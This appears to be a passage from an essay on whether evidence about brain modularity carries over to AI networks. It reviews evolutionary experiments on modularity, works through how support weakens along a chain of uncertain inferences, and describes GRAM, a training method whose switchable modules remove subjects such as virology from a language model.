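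In these networks, connectivity modularity is weak evidence of shared features and no evidence that removing a cluster would stop the network from recognizing one category of object. The networks are small by current standards and only classify images. The same comparison in a large language model would be more informative, because Han and colleagues found sets of neurons in such models that can be disabled with selective effects. Researchers could measure whether those neurons are more strongly connected to one another than to the rest, counting the connections that run through the shared stream.

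Even where researchers can find parts with distinct functions, they can't yet list all the parts of a large language model and describe what each one does. This doesn't show that models lack modules, because a system with millions of cleanly separated parts would also take a long time to explain.

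## What would a sound argument from brains to AI need?

An ablation shows what happens in one existing network. People who argue from brains usually want to know about networks nobody has examined, such as future models, or about what a new training method would produce. Evidence from brains could help answer these questions if the argument met certain conditions.

A sound argument would have to use "modular" in one sense throughout, or give evidence for each assumption that links one sense to another. It would also have to identify what made brains modular in that sense, and show that the same cause acts when engineers train an AI system. Suppose the publisher's atlas team sits on one floor because the lifts are slow. That gives no reason to expect colleagues to sit together at a company where everyone works online, since slow lifts don't affect them.

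Ngo and Salatiello both change the meaning of "modular" partway through their arguments. An argument that kept to one meaning could still fail if brains and AI systems don't share a cause of modularity. Two proposed causes have the advantage of having been tested in simulated evolution.

### Goals that change one part at a time

An animal that moves to a colder place has to keep warm in a new way, but it can go on walking and digesting as before. If environments often change like this, an organism with a separate part for each problem can adapt by changing only one part. Biologists call this hypothesis *modularly varying goals*.

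Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested it in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), using logic circuits and very small neural networks. The neural networks received a picture four pixels wide and two high, and had to recognize certain patterns in its left and right halves. When the goal was always to report whether both halves contained a pattern, the networks that evolved were not modular. In other runs, the goal switched every few generations between reporting whether both halves contained a pattern and reporting whether at least one did. These networks evolved one module for each half of the picture and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change when the goal did.

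Kashtan and Alon measured connectivity modularity with a version of Q that adjusts for the scores of random networks. They also found that the clusters matched the two halves of the task, which is evidence of specialization.

The AI Safety Camp team tried to reproduce the neural-network experiment in 2022 and mostly failed. Their networks came out tangled whether or not the goal changed, and varying the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents made no difference. They used a simpler way of choosing parents than the original experiment did, and they did not attempt the logic circuits. But they pointed out that an effect that is supposed to be this general shouldn't depend on such details.

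They suggested that their program may have been unable to find the modular solutions, or that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour a non-modular network that is good at that particular switch. If the second explanation is right, modules should have an advantage only when the next goal is new to the network, and the team proposed drawing each new goal from a large set of goals with the same subtasks.

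The failed replication doesn't refute the hypothesis, because another group had already seen the effect in a nearly identical task. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that changing goals made networks more modular, though the effect was weak when the goals changed too slowly. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, showed mathematically, in a very simple model, why such goals favour modules and speed up evolution. But *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of genes that switch one another on and off, in which alternating targets did not increase modularity for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes took part in the changing target. The effect seems to be real but sensitive to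 the set-up.

Evidence that this cause shaped brains is thin. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* looked for it in nature, but studied the chemical reactions of bacteria rather than brains. Clune and colleagues report that bacteria from more changeable environments have more modular networks of reactions. They add that nobody knows how many natural environments change one part at a time, or whether those environments change often enough to matter.

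It is also unclear whether anything similar happens in AI training. In Kashtan and Alon's experiment, the correct answer for the same picture changed whenever the goal switched, so evolution had to rewire the network each time, and modules made the rewiring quick. A language model usually learns many tasks from one shuffled collection of text, and the text indicates which task to do. The model can keep one set of weights for all of them, so being easy to rewire has no obvious advantage. The Safety Camp team wondered whether ordinary training might still amount to a changing goal, perhaps because each step uses different examples, but left the question open.

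### Connections that cost something

The other proposed cause is the cost of making and maintaining connections. Clune and colleagues tested it on the same eight-pixel task, with the fixed goal of reporting whether both halves contained a pattern. In one condition, evolution selected networks only for correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Correct answers still mattered more, because the cost affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

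| Result | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which the left and right inputs fell into different clusters | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solved the left half and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt when the goal changed from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt when it changed from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

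The first row measures connectivity modularity, and the next two measure how well the clusters and units matched the parts of the task. Clune and colleagues call this match "functional modularity", but here it counts as specialization, because nobody removed a cluster to see what the network could still do. The last two rows come closest to measuring functional modularity, since a network that adapts within three generations probably changed very little. But networks that evolved under a connection cost were also smaller, so they may have adapted faster partly because they had fewer connections to get right.

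A control experiment shows that the first row can easily mislead. Clune and colleagues gave networks a task that does not divide into halves, reporting whether any four of the eight pixels were on. A connection cost still raised Q, though by less than in the original task. The cost therefore produces some clustering even when the task has no separate parts. In the original task, which does divide into halves, the clusters failed to separate the two halves in 44 per cent of the runs.

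The evidence that connection cost shaped brains is much stronger than the evidence that changing goals did. Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems keep their total wiring short, and comparisons of real brains with random networks of the same geometry support the same conclusion. Geometry does not explain all of the brain's clusters, but it is the best-supported cause.

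Standard AI training does not penalize each connection. Engineers often penalize large weights, but the usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which falls when a signal is spread over more connections. One connection of strength 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two connections of strength 0.5 add 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. A penalty per connection would double instead. This may be one reason why Filan and colleagues found that penalties on weights had irregular effects on clustering.

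Engineers can penalize connections without giving a network's units positions in space. When Clune and colleagues penalized the number of connections instead of their length, the results were much the same. The learning method may matter more. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which penalizing long connections made a learning network more modular, but the result did not reappear with other learning algorithms.

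More recent work with modern training methods is encouraging. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), networks learned to navigate by trial and error while a penalty on connections rose. In two of the three tasks, they consistently developed separate modules for movement along the two axes. When the penalty rose further, the networks came to use only information about the goal, and eventually their performance collapsed. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) likewise found that pressure towards fewer active connections or units can lead networks learning several tasks to divide the work, even when they are designed without modules.

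But producing clusters doesn't always produce a division of labour. Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a penalty that discourages clusters from interacting. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the networks' circuits smaller but did not make the clusters more specialized. For this reason, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) instead makes groups of neurons compete for each input during training. The groups come to respond to different kinds of image without anyone assigning them a subject.

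A defensible argument from connection costs would be narrow: pressure to limit wiring helped make brains clustered, and a network trained with a similar penalty on connections will probably be clustered too. This argument would not apply to ordinary language models, and it would not yet show whether anyone could remove a cluster safely.

### How much support survives several steps?

A defender could reply that this standard is too strict, because people often reason from imperfect evidence and the four properties may well be correlated. Clune's networks simultaneously became more clustered, more specialized and easier to change. If the properties tend to occur together, evidence for one raises the probability of the others, and the bridging assumptions need not always hold.

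This is the best defence of the looser argument, and it is correct, but how much it helps depends on how strong the correlations are and how many steps the argument has. The probabilities in the following calculation are invented only to make the arithmetic easy.

Suppose that before considering brains, someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain AI network has densely connected clusters. The evidence from brains raises this to 80 per cent. The network has parts with separate jobs with probability 70 per cent if it is clustered and 30 per cent if it is not. An engineer can remove one ability and spare the rest with probability 60 per cent if the parts have separate jobs and 20 per cent if they do not. After the evidence from brains, the chance of separate jobs is

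0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62,

and the chance of clean removal is

0.62 × 0.6 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.448.

| Claim about the network | Before the evidence | After the evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has dense clusters | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| It has parts with separate jobs | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| An engineer can remove one ability and spare the rest | 40% | 44.8% | 4.8 points |

Each step keeps only 40 per cent of the gain, because each claim makes a difference of 40 points to the next (70 minus 30, and 60 minus 20). Another step of the same strength would leave a gain of less than two points. A gain of 4.8 points may be useful to someone deciding where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for relying on the removal of a dangerous ability.

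Multiplying 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 gives about 34 per cent, which is the chance that all three claims are true. The chance that removal works is higher, because removal also works in some networks where an earlier claim is false. Using 34 per cent instead would wrongly make the evidence appear to have lowered the probability from 40 per cent.

The table also depends on the assumption that the links are independent, so that once we know whether the parts have separate jobs, knowing whether they are densely connected gives us no further information about removal. Philosophers call this condition *screening off*. In *Dwindling Confirmation*, Roche and Shogenji proved that under this condition, support always shrinks along a chain of uncertain steps, on all thirteen main measures of support.

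Without the condition, support can disappear. In one of Roche and Shogenji's examples, someone draws a card from an ordinary pack. Learning that it is a heart raises the probability that it is a red jack, and learning that it is a red jack raises the probability that it is a diamond, but learning that it is a heart rules out a diamond. In another of their examples, the evidence supports the last claim in a chain more strongly than the one before it.

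We have little reason to expect screening off in AI networks. A connection cost might produce clusters and also limit traffic between them, which would make clustered parts unusually easy to remove. Alternatively, dense clusters might form around work that the whole network needs, as with the publisher's typesetters, while scattered groups, like the calendar makers, might be easier to do without. The next table adds these possibilities to the calculation. In every row, the overall chance of clean removal when the parts have separate jobs is still 60 per cent, but the rows divide it differently between clustered and unclustered networks.

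| Chance of clean removal if the parts have separate jobs and the network is clustered | The same, if the network is not clustered | Chance of clean removal after the evidence from brains |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 44.8% |
| 75% | 25% | 51.1% |
| 45% | 95% | 38.5% |

In the last row, evidence for clustering lowers the probability of clean removal, even though clusters make separate jobs more likely and separate jobs make clean removal more likely. A researcher who had tested each link separately would still have to measure all three properties in the same networks to tell which row applied.

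This weakening is also a reason to start with evidence close to the conclusion. Patients who lose language but keep their reasoning are direct evidence about functional modularity, so an argument from them about removing abilities from an AI model doesn't need a claim about wiring. The argument still has to show that whatever separated the two abilities in brains also acts during AI training.

### Spread out is not the same as inseparable

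Sceptics can make the same kind of mistake in reverse. They might observe that an ability involves units throughout a network, or draws on everything the network knows, and conclude that nobody could remove it without severely damaging the network's other abilities. The first observation concerns anatomical modularity and the second concerns encapsulation, but the conclusion concerns functional modularity.

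The publisher's calendar makers show that a part can be easy to do without even if it is scattered and unencapsulated. Language models provide real examples. Han and colleagues found neurons for different kinds of reasoning mixed together in the same layers, yet could disable one kind of reasoning with little effect on the others. In people, language doesn't seem to be encapsulated, since understanding a sentence seems to draw on a good deal of context, but some patients who lose language can still play chess.

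A failed search for clusters is also weak evidence against clean removal. With the invented numbers above and independent links, even certainty that a network has no dense clusters would lower the chance of clean removal only from 40 to 32 per cent.

A part that handles deception is unlikely to be encapsulated, but deception could still depend on a limited set of units that little else needs. The only way to settle whether it does is to try to remove deception.

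### What each practical aim requires

Since no single property guarantees the others, it makes sense to start from what someone wants to do with the network.

| Aim | Property it needs | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a process | Specialization, and anatomical modularity if the search is to end in one place | Compare how much each unit affects this process and others |
| Remove a capability | Functional modularity | Disable the part, test the other abilities, then see whether further training brings the capability back |
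| Explain a model part by part | Weak interactions between parts, of which encapsulation is the strictest form | Check whether a part behaves alone as it does inside the model |
| Limit what a component can know | Encapsulation | Change information elsewhere in the model and see whether the component responds |

Locating a process is the least demanding aim. A surgeon needs the tissue to be in one place, but a researcher studying an artificial network can work with ten thousand scattered units as easily as with adjacent ones. Anatomical modularity therefore matters less there than the comparison with brains suggests.

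Removal and explanation need different kinds of module, although people often hope that one kind will serve for both. An engineer who deletes a part and finds that the network has lost only its ability to do chemistry has not learned how the part did chemistry. Conversely, a part can be easy to explain but impossible to do without, such as a unit that only adds two numbers but is used in every calculation in the network. Explanation also doesn't require complete encapsulation. It may be enough for a part to receive a few kinds of information that a researcher can list, much as one thermometer per room was enough in Simon's building.

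Brains are least helpful as a guide when the aim is to limit what information a component can use. Even the human senses, the standard candidates for encapsulation, influence one another. Engineers who need such a limit can put the component in a separate program and control what they send to it. Training may produce a part that doesn't use outside information, but that part may still be able to use it after more training.

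### A model built to come apart

Roland and colleagues, who include researchers at the company AE Studio and at Anthropic, trained a language model to be functionally modular, rather than inferring functional modularity from brains or searching for it in a finished model. They wanted developers to be able to give a vetted laboratory a model that knows virology and give everyone else the same model without that knowledge. The safest known way to do this is *data filtering*, which means training a separate model from scratch for each group of users and leaving out the material that group should not have, so five versions require five training runs.

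Their method, *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* or GRAM, needs one run. It starts with a transformer and adds small modules to every block, one for each restricted subject. In each block, the model calculates

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is what the block receives, E₁ is the large core component and the other E's are the added modules. Each *m* is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off, and the core is always on.

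Labels on the training text determine which parts of the network learn from it. The core and the virology module together predict text about virology. Training on that text always adjusts the virology module, but adjusts the rest of the network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Training on general text adjusts the core, and occasionally switches on a random module as well so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, a developer removes virology knowledge by switching off the virology module.

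Roland and colleagues measured success with a *compute ratio*. They trained an ordinary model on all the data and recorded how well it predicted each subject at every stage. A ratio of 0.6 means that the modified model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary one did after 60 per cent of its training. The ideal is 1 or more for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should not.

The first experiment used a model of 26 million parameters and two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table compares GRAM with data filtering and with two methods that need less compute. LoRA trains small add-ons after the main model is finished, and MaxEnt is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. The last column shows the result after further training on a small sample of the removed stories, which tests whether the knowledge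 comes back.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Switching off a module had almost exactly the same effect as never training on the topic. The removed topics still scored 0.77 because a story about aliens has much in common with any other story, so a model can learn most of what it needs from the other topics. But after MaxEnt, the "forgotten" topics returned almost completely, so that method had mainly hidden them.

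The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialized code). GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to those of data filtering. GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were on at once, and its performance on virology stayed the same with all four on, although they had never been combined in training. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, there are sixteen possible versions of the model.

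GRAM also did better when half of the training data had no labels. Data filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled virology as general text, and their ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialize, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar text, even when that text has no label.

In the story models, the separation came mostly from controlling what each part of the network learned. The researchers varied how often the shared part learned from the restricted topics. When it never did, removed topics scored 0.69 and kept topics 0.88. When it always did, removed topics scored 0.89 and kept topics 1.04, and further training brought the removed topics back to 0.97. The network had separate modules in both cases, so the modules alone were not enough. Controlling what each part learned also somewhat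 reduced performance on the topics the model was supposed to keep.

This is direct evidence of functional modularity, and it doesn't depend on the other three senses. The virology module of the 800-million-parameter model isn't in one place, since it is split into 24 pieces, one in each block. It isn't encapsulated either, because every piece reads the stream that the whole model shares. Switching the module off limits the knowledge available to the whole model, but while it is on, it can use information from elsewhere and other parts can use its results.

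Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, GRAM fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects, which is a good sign. But they caution that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. They also used only about half a million tokens per subject when trying to recover the removed knowledge. Someone with more data could probably recover more, as they could with a filtered model.

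The work is preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in its production models. Nobody has tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The compute ratio measures how well a model predicts text, which is not quite the same as whether it could help someone grow a virus. Some abilities may also overlap too much for any method to separate, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. GRAM requires labels for at least part of the training text. Labeling virology papers is feasible, but labeling the text relevant to deception would be much harder, because a model can learn about other people's beliefs from almost any novel, news report or conversation.
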